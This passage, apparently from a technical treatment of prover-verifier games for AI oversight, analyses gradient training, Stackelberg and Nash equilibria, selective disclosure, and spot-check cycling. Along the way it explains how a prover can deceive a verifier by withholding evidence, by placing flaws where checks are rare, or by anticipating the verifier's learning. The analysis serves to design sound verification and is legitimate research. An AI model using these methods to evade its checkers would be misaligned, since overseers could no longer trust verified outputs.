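Soundness is the same in all of them. A prover with a false claim can send a 0 or a blank, and the verifier assigns either one a probability of 4.5%. No new prover could do better, because it cannot send 1 under the rules. With λ = 0.05, the protocol has an error of about 4.5% on both true and false claims, and both errors shrink as λ does.

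Having *b* below 1 even helps, because if the prover revealed every zero as well as every one, the verifier would never see a blank and so could not learn to reject blanks. Accepting blanks would not hurt that verifier's performance until a prover started sending them.

### Unravelling

Economists studied much the same game long before anyone trained a prover. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) described a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the customer buys. He can conceal data but can't misreport it, perhaps because a demonstration would expose a lie. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

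Suppose a product is worth 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. If sellers never disclosed the value, buyers would value every product at 20. A seller whose product is worth 30 would therefore do better to prove it, and buyers would then value undisclosed products at 15. That would lead a seller whose product is worth 20 to disclose too, and buyers would value undisclosed products at 10. Economists call this *unravelling*. Following the partial gradient in the erasure game produces a gradual version of the same process, with only two values to separate.

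Milgrom proved the result without going through the stages. Whatever the salesman reports in equilibrium, the buyer must value the product at least as highly as after full disclosure, or the salesman would have disclosed everything. The buyer's valuations must also be right on average, so if they are never too low, they are never too high either. The salesman's reports therefore conceal nothing that matters to the buyer. The buyer in such an equilibrium assumes that any missing information is as bad as it could be, and the trained verifier treats blanks in the same way.

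The salesman's game also has a babbling equilibrium. Milgrom excluded it by requiring a *sequential equilibrium*, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to every report, including reports that the salesman never makes. The convergence theorem does not need this requirement because it assumes that the prover sends every permitted message at the start, so the verifier learns what a 1 means before the prover has settled on a strategy.

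Unravelling also depends on the buyer knowing that the salesman has the data. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985, as others did later, and found that informed sellers with bad news stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Provers will likewise sometimes fail to find a proof of a true claim. Suppose the prover in the erasure game has proof for only 80% of true claims and must send a blank for the rest. It sends a 1 whenever it can and, once *b* has fallen to 0, a blank for every false claim. One blank in six then accompanies a true claim. With λ = 0.05, the verifier gives blanks a probability of about 20%, so the error on false claims is more than four times as large as before, even though both players are at an equilibrium.

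### A prover that can commit

Unravelling need not happen if a sender can commit to a disclosure policy. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender chooses in advance what kind of information the receiver will get and cannot distort or hide the result. The receiver knows the policy and updates its beliefs correctly, so those beliefs average out to the prior, and the sender controls only how widely they spread.

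Whether a wide spread benefits the sender depends on the shape of its payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that disclosing nothing is optimal if the payoff is concave (bending downwards), and that full disclosure is optimal if it is convex (bending upwards). The prover's payoff in the erasure game is the logarithm of the verifier's probability, which is concave, so disclosing nothing is best for the same reason as in the three-message game. Proving a true claim raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.955 and the prover's payoff by 0.65, while exposing a false claim lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.045 and the payoff by 2.40.

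Many payoffs are neither concave nor convex. In the main example in *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge acquits everyone with no information and convicts 30% with full information. The prosecutor's best investigation clears four out of seven innocent defendants and groups the rest with the guilty. Half of this group is guilty, so the judge convicts everyone in it, which is 60% of all defendants.

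The prosecutor can carry out the same plan through the erasure channel. If guilt is the bit 1, the prosecutor plays *a* = 0 and *b* = 4/7, revealing some of the zeros so that a blank is more likely to be a 1. With the prover's logarithmic payoff and λ = 0.05, this plan would do worse than silence. At a prior of 30%, the prover's average loss is about 1.15 under silence, 1.65 under the prosecutor's plan and 2.18 under full disclosure.

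A different score could reverse the leading prover's choice. If its reward were the square of the verifier's probability, which is convex, it would do best to disclose everything. The partial gradient depends much less on the score, because with the verifier held fixed, any reward that rises with the probability gives the prover a reason to prove its true claims.

Silence also depends on the prover's commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a result by Titova and Zhang for senders who want the same thing whatever the facts are. Such a sender can do as well without commitment as with it only if some optimal policy involves no randomness and leaves the sender no reason to reveal the facts fully. Silence in the erasure game involves no randomness, but a prover that sees a 1 would rather show it, and nothing stops a prover that uses its partial gradient from doing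 so.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports experiments in which people responded to commitment broadly as this theory predicts. The sender first chose a plan, which the receiver saw. After learning the facts, the sender could secretly revise it, and the experimenters varied the probability that the original plan would count. In theory, a higher probability should make senders reveal less when they can withhold evidence but not lie, and more when they can lie. The subjects moved in those directions, but some senders gave too little weight to their own commitment and disclosed more verifiable information than was good for them. A prover that uses only its partial gradient makes an extreme version of this mistake.

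### When the verifier gains nothing by leading

In the erasure game, a verifier that leads would do no better than one that moves simultaneously. In the honest equilibrium, the verifier already outputs 0.955 on every true claim and 0.045 on every false one, the same values it would output if it had access to the bit. Anil and colleagues report that gradient descent converges to the verifier-leading equilibria in this game too, but they showed this only for starting points near those equilibria.

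Their general argument that verifier-leading equilibria are also Nash equilibria relies on a perfect protocol. Economists have found conditions under which a listener gains nothing from committing to a rule in advance, even when the best possible rule makes mistakes. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) considered a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request after the speaker presents one of the statements available to the speaker. They proved that if the number of possible situations is finite, every rule that is optimal with commitment is also the listener's strategy in some equilibrium without it.

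In one of their examples, a television programme wants a guest with strong views. 20% of candidates are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% have no views but can pretend to be either, and 30% have no views and can only stay silent. The best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view, which is wrong only for the 30% who pretend. If all the pretenders claimed to be doves, most self-described doves would be pretenders, and the programme would want to break its rule. If the pretenders divide equally between the two claims, four in seven self-described doves are genuine, and the programme has no reason to break it. The best rule to commit to can therefore be an equilibrium, but only if the pretenders, who don't care which claim they make, divide in a suitable way.

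The theorem doesn't extend to every listener with more than two actions. Glazer and Rubinstein give a counterexample with three actions, in which the listener would abandon the best rule after hearing one of the statements. A verifier that reports a probability has a continuous range of actions, so its case requires a different theorem.

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) studies a game in which an agent holds some evidence and can show all or part of it, and a principal then chooses a reward. In the main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, a quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. In equilibrium, those with good news show it and get 90. Everyone else shows nothing and gets 50, the average worth of that group.

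The dean would like to pay less to the professors with bad news, but committing to a salary policy doesn't make that possible. Those professors will reveal the bad news only if doing so pays at least as well as silence. To separate them from the professors with no evidence, the dean would have to pay them more, although they are worth less.

The theorem says that the equilibrium outcome is the same as the best outcome with commitment under the following conditions:

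- The agent can always reveal everything, and if one type can imitate a second and the second can imitate a third, the first can also imitate the third.
- The agent wants a higher reward whatever the evidence is.
- For every belief, the principal's payoff varies smoothly with the reward and has a single peak.
- The equilibrium is *truth-leaning*: an agent who is indifferent reveals everything, and the principal takes unexpected evidence at face value.

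Hart and colleagues show that the result can fail if any one of these conditions is not met. For example, if the professors with bad news wanted a salary close to 50, the dean could commit to paying 30 for bad news and 70 for silence. These professors would then be willing to reveal their news, which they would never do in an equilibrium without commitment. The three-action counterexample violates a different condition. In one of its two situations, the listener's payoffs are 0, −1 and 1, ordered from the speaker's least favourite action to the favourite, so they dip in the middle instead of having one peak.

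A verifier with a smoothed log loss meets the condition on the principal, because its loss falls until the probability reaches the best value for its belief and rises after that. The erasure game in which only 80% of true claims have proofs meets the other conditions. It has no perfect protocol, so Anil and colleagues' argument doesn't apply, but the evidence-game theorem does. A leading verifier would still give blanks a probability of about 20%. To treat false claims differently from true claims without proof, it would have to give a message of 0 a higher probability than a blank, even though only false claims produce a 0.

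In games like these, someone who wants the verifier-leading outcome can look for a Nash equilibrium instead of calculating the prover's response, but not every Nash equilibrium gives that outcome. In one variant of the salary example, some professors have both an acceptance letter and a rejection letter, and could show only the acceptance. There is an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean would take an unexpected acceptance letter as a sign of a hidden rejection. This equilibrium is also sequential, and only the truth-leaning condition excludes it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome as truth-leaning, at least in games without coincidental ties, by excluding equilibria that a group of sender types could profitably abandon together, but gradient training imposes neither condition.

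### What the game takes for granted

The rules of the erasure game guarantee that a 1 is truthful. Without that guarantee, provers with true claims and provers with false ones would all send whichever message earned the most credit. All the messages in use would then be equally credible, and the verifier would learn nothing from them. In a realistic prover-verifier game, the prover can send anything, and a message is evidence only if the verifier can check it against the input. The verifier has to learn how to do that, whereas the verifier in the erasure game doesn't see the input.

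The game is also tiny, with only two inputs, and the proofs treat the prover as two adjustable probabilities rather than as a network whose weights affect many messages at once. The full version has several kinds of blank, which the proofs merge into one, treating them as interchangeable. But if the prover starts out sending one kind mostly with ones and another mostly with zeros, the verifier will at first interpret them differently, and the merged game leaves out how training continues from there. Small networks trained on a version with 16 messages did reach the honest protocol.

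The convergence theorem for the simultaneous game also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that the verifier is always close to its best response. The verifier's three formulas depend on this. If a slow verifier instead begins with q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.8, the wrong way round, the prover's partial slope for *a* is log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39, so the prover starts to withhold its ones. If the prover learns quickly enough, it may almost stop sending ones before the verifier has received enough of them to learn what they mean.

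## Where gradient training settles, and which player acts as leader

The relative learning speed of the two networks matters beyond the erasure game, because it can determine whether training moves toward a given point or away from it. In a zero-sum game, a player that learns slowly enough ends up where a Stackelberg leader would, even though neither player looks ahead. This result applies only partly to provers and verifiers, because they have a common interest whenever a claim is true.

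### When a resting point attracts

Suppose that each network has a single weight, *x* for the verifier and *y* for the prover, and that their losses are L_v and L_p. The *joint gradient field* is the pair of partial gradients:

ω(*x*, *y*) = (∂L_v/∂*x*, ∂L_p/∂*y*)

In simultaneous gradient play, the weights move against ω and come to rest where both slopes are zero. Whether such a point attracts nearby weights depends on how the slopes change around it. The *Jacobian* is the table of these four rates of change:

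| | As *x* changes | As *y* changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's slope | A | B |
| Prover's slope | C | D |

A and D are the curvatures of each player's loss in its own weight. B and C are the rates at which the slope of each player's loss changes as the other player's weight changes.

The eigenvalues of this matrix show what happens to a small displacement from the resting point. Mazumdar and colleagues use the standard result that nearby weights converge to the point exponentially fast if every eigenvalue has a positive real part and the steps are small enough. If any real part is negative, some displacements grow. If an eigenvalue has an imaginary part, the weights also circle the point. With one weight per player, both real parts are positive exactly when A + D > 0 and AD − BC > 0. If the players have different learning rates, the top row is multiplied by the verifier's rate and the bottom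 row by the prover's.

The conditions for an equilibrium are different and don't involve B or C. A resting point is a local Nash equilibrium if A and D are both positive, because each player's loss is then at a local minimum in that player's own direction.

For a local verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, D must still be positive, because the prover must be playing a best response. The verifier's own curvature matters less than the curvature of its loss once the prover has responded to each change in *x*, which in a zero-sum game is A − BC/D. With many weights, A, B, C and D become matrices, the expression becomes A − BD⁻¹C, and "positive" becomes "positive definite", which means curving upward in every direction.

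In a zero-sum game C = −B, so the Stackelberg expression equals A + B²/D. B²/D is never negative, so every point that passes the Nash test also passes the Stackelberg test. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) and *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) proved this at about the same time. The converse is false, because a point with negative A fails the Nash test but still passes the Stackelberg test if B²/D is large enough.

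### A point that attracts without being a Nash equilibrium

Here is a zero-sum game in which that happens. The verifier chooses *x* to minimise *f*, and the prover chooses *y* to maximise it:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = −*x*²/2 + 2*xy* − *y*² = *x*²/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

The second form is easier to interpret. The prover does best by matching *x* exactly, and the verifier's loss is then *x*²/2. The verifier can reduce its loss by moving *x* away from the prover's value, but if the prover then matches *x* again, the verifier's loss is larger the farther *x* is from zero.

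The slope of the verifier's loss is −*x* + 2*y*, and the slope of the prover's loss, −*f*, is −2*x* + 2*y*. Both are zero only at the origin, where A = −1, B = 2, C = −2 and D = 2. Since A is negative, the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. If the prover stays at 0, the verifier's loss is −*x*²/2, so the verifier can lower its loss by moving in either direction.

A verifier that leads would still choose *x* = 0, because the prover's best response is always *y* = *x*, which gives the verifier a loss of *x*²/2. The formula gives the same result, since A − BC/D = −1 + 2 = 1 is positive. The origin is therefore a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, and it is global because the prover's best response is *y* = *x* for every *x*.

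Whether training settles at the origin depends on the verifier's learning rate, *v*, and the prover's, *p*. The Jacobian has trace 2*p* − *v* and determinant −2*vp* + 4*vp* = 2*vp*. Because the determinant is always positive, the sign of the trace decides stability. The origin attracts if the verifier learns less than twice as fast as the prover (*v* < 2*p*) and repels if *v* > 2*p*.

| Verifier's rate : prover's rate | Eigenvalues | What happens near the origin |
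|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | −1.5 ± 2.78i | The weights spiral outward |
| 2 : 1 | ±2i | They circle at a constant distance |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | They spiral inward |
| 1 : 5 | 1.30 and 7.70 | They approach without circling |

The verifier is at the top of a hill, so it would normally slide off. If it drifts to a positive *x*, the prover raises *y* toward *x*, and once *y* exceeds *x*/2, the verifier's slope changes sign and pushes *x* back toward zero. A slow prover takes too long to raise *y* past *x*/2.

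These calculations treat training as continuous movement, but discrete steps behave in much the same way. Suppose both players use a step size of 0.01 and the prover takes one step per round. The weights still converge to the origin, though very slowly, if the verifier takes two steps per round, but they spiral away if it takes three.

The game belongs to a large family that Mazumdar and colleagues used to prove their result about non-Nash attracting points for zero-sum games. They suggested that such points are artefacts of the learning algorithm, but Fiez and colleagues argued that many are Stackelberg equilibria. Fiez and colleagues proved that when each player has one weight, every non-Nash point that attracts under equal learning rates is a Stackelberg equilibrium, provided the follower's own loss curves upward there. There are exceptions when the players have more weights, but they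 found it difficult to produce any by generating random matrices. Jin and colleagues showed that if neither player's loss has the right curvature, a point can attract without being a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Slow players lead

The same construction works with the roles reversed. Let the verifier minimise, and the prover maximise,

*g*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*)² − *y*²/2

Now the verifier does best by tracking the prover, with *x* = −*y*, and the prover would leave the origin if the verifier were held fixed. The origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, and gradient training converges to it only if the prover learns less than twice as fast as the verifier.

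If the verifier learns five times as fast as the prover, training would therefore settle at the origin of the second game but not the first. The reverse would hold if the prover learns five times as fast as the verifier. If they learn at the same rate, both origins attract, so training could end up at a point that suits either leader.

Jin and colleagues proved a general version for zero-sum games. As the ratio of the fast player's learning rate to the slow player's grows without limit, the attracting points become exactly the strict local Stackelberg equilibria led by the slow player, apart from points where the fast player's loss is flat in some direction. They also showed that for any fixed ratio, some games have a local Stackelberg equilibrium that isn't an attracting point, and some have an attracting point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium for either leader.

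Training can only use a finite ratio of learning rates. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves that each strict local Stackelberg equilibrium has its own finite threshold ratio above which it always attracts, and that any other attracting point has a finite threshold above which it always repels. In one of the paper's examples, where each player has two weights, the follower must learn more than twice as fast as the leader. In the first game above, the follower only needs to learn at half the verifier's speed.

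These thresholds depend on the curvatures at the point in question, and nobody knows those curvatures until training reaches the point. The theorem therefore supports making the intended leader slow but doesn't specify how slow.

### Why this works, and when it stops working

Suppose the prover learns so fast that it is always at its best response, *r*(*x*). A verifier that leads would follow its total gradient:

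dL_v/d*x* = ∂L_v/∂*x* + (∂L_v/∂*y*) · *r*′(*x*)

The partial gradient omits the last term, which is the effect of the prover's reaction. But in a zero-sum game the prover's best response maximises L_v, so ∂L_v/∂*y* is zero there, the last term is zero, and the partial gradient equals the total gradient. Economists call this the *envelope theorem*. In the first game, the partial slope at *y* = *x* is −*x* + 2*x* = *x*, which is also the slope of *x*²/2.

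When interests partly coincide, the prover's best response need not be a maximum or minimum of the verifier's loss, and the last term can remain. Suppose *x* is how much checking a verifier does and *y* is how much evidence a prover supplies. Checking is costly and evidence is valuable to the verifier, while the prover supplies as much evidence as the checking demands:

L_v = *x*²/2 − *y*

L_p = (*y* − *x*)²/2

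With *y* held fixed, the slope of the verifier's loss is *x*, so the verifier reduces its checking to zero. The prover then supplies no evidence, and the verifier's loss is 0. A leading verifier would account for the fact that more checking brings more evidence. The total slope of its loss is *x* − 1, so it would choose *x* = 1 and get a loss of −½. Ordinary training doesn't reach that point at any ratio of learning rates, because the verifier's partial gradient leaves out the effect of its checking on the prover.

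How far this affects the game of Anil and colleagues depends on how freely the prover can choose its messages. On any single problem, the message affects both players' losses only by changing the probability of "yes". If the prover can pick the best message for each problem separately, a small change in any of these messages has no first-order effect on that probability, so it has none on either loss. The envelope theorem then holds for each problem, and a fast prover makes the verifier a leader. But a prover network with shared weights can accept a worse message on one problem in exchange for a better one on another. At its best response, a small change in its weights has no first-order effect on its own average loss but may still have one on the verifier's.

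A fast verifier does not make the prover a leader in the same way. In the erasure game, the verifier assigns one probability to all blanks, which balances its errors on withheld 1s against its errors on withheld 0s. The prover's loss would be lower if that probability were higher, whether the withheld bit is a 1 or a 0, so its loss is not flat at the verifier's best response. This is why a slow prover that follows its partial gradient discloses its 1s, while a true leader would disclose nothing.

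Common interests also affect which Nash equilibria attract gradient training. In a zero-sum game, every point that meets the local Nash condition attracts, whatever the learning rates. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that this guarantee fails when players have the same loss. For example, if both players minimise *x*²/2 + 2*xy* + *y*²/2, neither can gain by moving away from the origin on its own, but both do better if one increases its variable and the other decreases its variable by the same amount. The Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so training moves away from the origin from almost every starting point, which lowers the loss for both players. A prover and verifier that are badly coordinated on true claims could escape in the same way, although their conflict over false claims might prevent it.

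### Fast verifiers and fast provers in practice

The two main papers on prover-verifier games seem to give opposite advice about which player should learn faster. Anil and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 verifier updates per prover update in the erasure game, and chose five because it made training more stable and consistent. Hammond and Adam-Day, who want the verifier to lead, describe training the prover faster, in an inner loop. They cite a theorem by Fiez and colleagues that if such training starts close enough to a local verifier-leading equilibrium, it converges with high probability to the neighbourhood of that equilibrium.

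The two recommendations address different problems. Anil and colleagues found that extra verifier updates were especially useful early in training, when they helped stop the verifier from ignoring the prover. A fast prover is more useful later, when the verifier already reads the prover's messages but still accepts some false claims.

In rough outline, training of the blue-plus verifier started with one verifier update per prover update, which the researchers found was faster than using more and worked just as well. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps, they increased the number of prover updates, up to a maximum of 15. They report that this kind of adjustment speeds up the change from a nearly robust protocol to a fully robust one. Before the game began, they also trained the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its first messages would probably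 contain something useful.

These choices were practical, and the paper doesn't test the fast-prover theory by comparing the verifiers that different ratios produce. Hammond and Adam-Day don't make this comparison either, and they acknowledge that their graph experiments left out some of the more advanced methods for finding Stackelberg equilibria.

### Correcting the verifier's gradient

Instead of relying on speed, a programmer can add the missing term. The prover's response curve is usually unknown, but its slope can be calculated from second derivatives. This gives the *Stackelberg gradient* for a leading verifier, in the form used by Fiez and colleagues:

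∇_v L_v − ∇_p L_v (∇²_p L_p)⁻¹ ∇_pv L_p

The subscripts *v* and *p* mean derivatives with respect to the verifier's and the prover's weights. The correction is easiest to read from right to left. ∇_pv L_p is the change in the prover's slope when the verifier moves. Multiplying it by the inverse of the *Hessian* (the matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss) and reversing the sign gives the distance the prover must move to make its slope zero again. Multiplying by ∇_p L_v then gives the effect of that movement on the verifier's loss.

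In the first game, the corrected slope is (−*x* + 2*y*) + 2(*x* − *y*) = *x*. The prover's weight no longer appears, so the origin is attracting at any learning rates. Fiez and colleagues proved that in every zero-sum game, the only attracting points of this method are local Stackelberg equilibria. They warn that in other games it can also settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria, or cycle.

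The difficulty is the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a prover with a million weights. Programs can avoid writing it out in full, but Hammond and Adam-Day describe the required calculation as intractable for large provers. Two approximations require less computation.

*Unrolling* simulates a few of the prover's learning steps and differentiates the verifier's loss through them. The method comes from generative adversarial networks, where the generator's update included the effect of several future discriminator updates. As the number of simulated steps grows, the simulated prover approaches its best response, and the gradient approaches the Stackelberg gradient.

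*LOLA* (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) replaces the inverse Hessian with the opponent's learning rate. The player assumes its opponent will take one ordinary gradient step and estimates how its own move will change that step. The estimate uses the opponent's current position, so it is a little cruder than unrolling a single step.

The two small games show what each method achieves. In the table, the simulated prover's step size is 0.1.

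| Verifier's update | Verifier's slope in the first game | When the origin attracts | Checking level *x* reached in the evidence game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial gradient | −*x* + 2*y* | Verifier less than 2 times as fast | 0 |
| LOLA | −0.6*x* + 1.6*y* | Less than 3.3 times as fast | 0.1 |
| One unrolled step | −0.28*x* + 1.28*y* | Less than 7.1 times as fast | 0.1 |
| Two unrolled steps | 0.18*x* + 0.82*y* | Always | 0.19 |
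| Stackelberg gradient | *x* | Always | 1 |

In the zero-sum game, two simulated steps of foresight are enough to make the origin attract at every ratio of learning rates. In the evidence game, the verifier has to foresee most of the prover's reaction before it gets most of the benefit. Two steps produce less than a fifth of the checking that a leader would choose, and it would take 22 steps to reach 0.9.

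In the evidence game, LOLA settles at 0.1, which is the learning rate that the verifier attributes to the prover. The Nash level is 0 and the Stackelberg level is 1. Fiez and colleagues note that outside zero-sum games, LOLA's resting points need not be equilibria of either kind. LOLA can also fail to converge. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a remedy by Letcher and colleagues (2019), which blends LOLA with an older method called LookAhead. When every player uses it, training is guaranteed to converge to stable resting points from nearby starting weights, but a stable resting point need not be a sound protocol.

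### A prover that anticipates the verifier

Any of these corrections could be applied to the prover instead, with much worse results. In the erasure game, a prover that takes the verifier's full reaction into account becomes silent. LOLA and short unrolling include only part of that reaction, so whether they also silence the prover depends on how much they include.

Suppose the prover includes a fraction ρ of the correction for the verifier's response. In the notation of the erasure game, its slope for *a*, the probability of showing a 1, is ρ*u* − log(1 + *u*), where *u* is the full correction. At the starting point *a* = *b* = 0.5, *u* is 0.91, so the slope changes sign when ρ is about 0.71. If ρ is smaller, the prover still begins to disclose its ones.

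At the honest end, where *a* = 1 and *b* is below 1, *u* is 20, and the slope now changes sign at ρ = 3.04/20, or about 0.15. A prover that foresees more than about 15% of the verifier's reaction would move away from fully disclosing its ones, so honest disclosure in this game depends on the prover being almost completely short-sighted.

A prover could develop this kind of foresight without anyone programming it. A team might try several prover configurations, run the whole game with each, and keep the one that convinces the final verifier most often. That score depends partly on how the verifier reacted to the prover during training, so the selection favours provers that influence how the verifier learns, even if every update uses a partial gradient. The team could avoid this by judging each configuration by the accuracy of the verifier it produces.

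### What generative adversarial networks showed

Much of the early evidence about where gradient training settles comes from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data, usually images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. GANs were the leading way to generate images for several years, and researchers wanted to know what kind of equilibrium, if any, they reached.

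Fiez and colleagues trained GANs with ordinary simultaneous gradients, and some runs converged to points that were Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria, where the generator and discriminator performed well. Fiez and colleagues also cite experiments by others in which several successful training methods ended at non-Nash points. When they gave the generator a Stackelberg gradient, the circling that often affects GAN training disappeared, and training reached good solutions with learning rates that could make the ordinary method cycle.

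Fiez and Ratliff later varied the ratio of learning rates on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. A suitable ratio considerably improved the images' scores on a standard measure of quality. The best ratio depended on how strongly they penalised the discriminator's gradients, so the two settings had to be tuned together.

Experience with GANs is useful for prover-verifier games, but copying the training settings could be a mistake. A GAN is trained to produce a good generator, which corresponds to the prover because it tries to get its output accepted. The theory therefore treats the generator as the leader, and engineers often let the discriminator learn faster. In a prover-verifier game, however, the goal is a good verifier. If the verifier learns faster, as the discriminator does in a GAN, training favours points that suit a leading prover wherever the two players' interests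 conflict.

The standard of success also differs. A GAN can be useful if its images usually look good, but a verifier also has to withstand provers it wasn't trained against.

### What local theory can miss

In another game from Jin and colleagues, a verifier at a local equilibrium does much worse against a new prover. The verifier minimises and the prover maximises

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 0.2*xy* − cos *y*

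Let *x* range from −1 to 1 and *y* from −2π to 2π. The verifier's best commitment is *x* = 0. The prover then has two equally good attacks, *y* = π and *y* = −π, and the verifier's loss is 1 against either. Moving *x* away from 0 makes one of the attacks stronger, and the direction determines which one.

Gradient training doesn't stay at *x* = 0. If the prover starts near π, the slope of the verifier's loss is 0.2*y*, or about 0.63, so the verifier lowers *x* to reduce its loss from this attack until it reaches −1. The prover adjusts to *y* = 2.94, and the verifier's loss is now 0.39. Neither player can then improve by a small change.

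But a new prover could use *y* = −3.34 instead, which raises the verifier's loss to 1.65. Training against one attack has made the verifier much more vulnerable to another, and its training loss doesn't show this. A faster prover wouldn't help, because it would only reach the local maximum it was already approaching. The verifier needs to train against both attacks, either from several provers or from one prover that restarts its search from different points.

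The theorems about attracting points also make assumptions about curvature that neural networks usually violate. In many networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. The loss is therefore flat in some directions, and the best response is a set of weights instead of a single point. Jin and colleagues' theorem does not cover points where the fast player's loss is flat, and the Stackelberg gradient requires an invertible Hessian. Even the erasure game has a line of Nash equilibria instead of an isolated one.

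Some algorithms are designed to avoid non-Nash points. In *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019) introduced a method for zero-sum games. Its only attracting resting points are local Nash equilibria. In *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that another method, which uses second derivatives, converges only to such points, and they extended it to games with constraints on the strategies.

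This is a reasonable goal if a perfect protocol exists. Without one, these methods might avoid the verifier's best commitment. In the first game above, the only resting point is the origin, which is not a Nash equilibrium, so a method that accepts only Nash equilibria would have no point to converge to.

*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) brings this kind of analysis to language models by training a generator and a verifier together to fill in tax forms. The generator proposes an entry, and the verifier either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. The generator can then keep or revise its entry. Both models are rewarded for correctness, so the generator has no reason to mislead the verifier. The training improved accuracy for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

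Yu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about step sizes and noise, training follows the joint gradient field, and any isolated point that attracts it is a resting point. They call such points candidate local equilibria, because an equilibrium also requires each model to be at a local optimum of its own reward. The proof doesn't establish that condition, and the first game shows that an attracting point can fail to meet it. If theory can guarantee no more than this when both models are rewarded for being correct, a game with a deceptive prover needs at least as much checking after training.

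## Cycling between new attacks and new defences

When a claim is false, the prover and verifier are rewarded for opposite outcomes. If the verifier can also check only part of a proof, there may be no stable equilibrium for training to reach. The prover learns to put the flaw where the verifier rarely checks. The verifier then learns to check there, and the prover moves the flaw back.

### A spot-check game

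Suppose a proof has two steps and the claim is false, so one of the steps must contain a flaw. The prover chooses which. The verifier has time to inspect only one step, and it rejects the proof if it finds the flaw and accepts it otherwise. (Rejecting everything would also stop false claims, but the verifier would then fail on true ones, so the game leaves that option out.)

A verifier that always inspected step 1 would accept every false claim, because the prover would always put the flaw in step 2. A predictable prover would also fail, because the verifier would inspect the step with the flaw. At the only equilibrium, each player picks either step with equal probability. The verifier then accepts half of the false claims wherever the prover puts the flaws, so its soundness error is 1/2. Because the game is zero-sum, a verifier that committed to its strategy first would choose the same mix.

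As in the soft-drink test, repetition makes an error of 1/2 tolerable. With ten separately written proofs, a false claim gets through only once in 1,024 attempts on average. But this holds only if the verifier inspects the two steps equally often. If it inspects step 1 in 90% of rounds, a prover that always puts the flaw in step 2 gets through all ten rounds 35% of the time.

Let the verifier inspect step 1 with probability ½ + *x*, and let the prover put the flaw there with probability ½ + *y*. The probability that the verifier is wrong is

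F = (½ + *x*)(½ − *y*) + (½ − *x*)(½ + *y*) = ½ − 2*xy*

The verifier tries to lower F and the prover tries to raise it. With simultaneous gradient steps of size η, the updates are

*x* → *x* + 2η*y*

*y* → *y* − 2η*x*

The verifier moves toward the step that contains more flaws, and the prover moves away from the step that the verifier inspects more. If we square both updates and add them, the cross terms cancel and the new squared distance from equilibrium is (1 + 4η²)(*x*² + *y*²), so the players spiral outward. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 4% per step, and a pair that starts 0.1 away from equilibrium is 0.4 away after 71 steps, or a little over two laps. Soon afterwards the probabilities reach their limits of 0 and 1, and the players keep circling along the edges.

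Smaller steps only slow the spiral down. Even with infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Changing their relative learning speeds only turns the circle into an ellipse, because each player's loss is linear in its own variable and so has no curvature to pull the player back.

### A verifier caught at the wrong moment

Suppose training stops when *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0. The verifier inspects step 1 90% of the time, but the prover it trained with is then dividing its flaws evenly between the two steps, so that prover fools it only half the time. A new prover, trained against this frozen verifier, would put every flaw in step 2 and succeed 90% of the time.

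A quarter of a lap later, *x* is 0 and the verifier inspects both steps equally often. No prover can now fool it more than half the time. Its training partner, which currently favours one of the steps, also fools it exactly half the time. The best and worst verifiers in the cycle therefore have the same error rate in training.

Averages over the cycle are just as misleading. On a circle of radius 0.4, the error rate in training ranges from 34% to 66% and averages 50%. The verifier's probability of inspecting step 1 also averages 50%. Both averages match the equilibrium, although the verifier is usually some distance from it.

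### How general the problem is

This behaviour also occurs in games other than the spot-check game. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of learning rules that includes versions of gradient descent. A player using one of these rules keeps a running total of what each option would have earned, then picks the mix of options with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for relying on too few of them.

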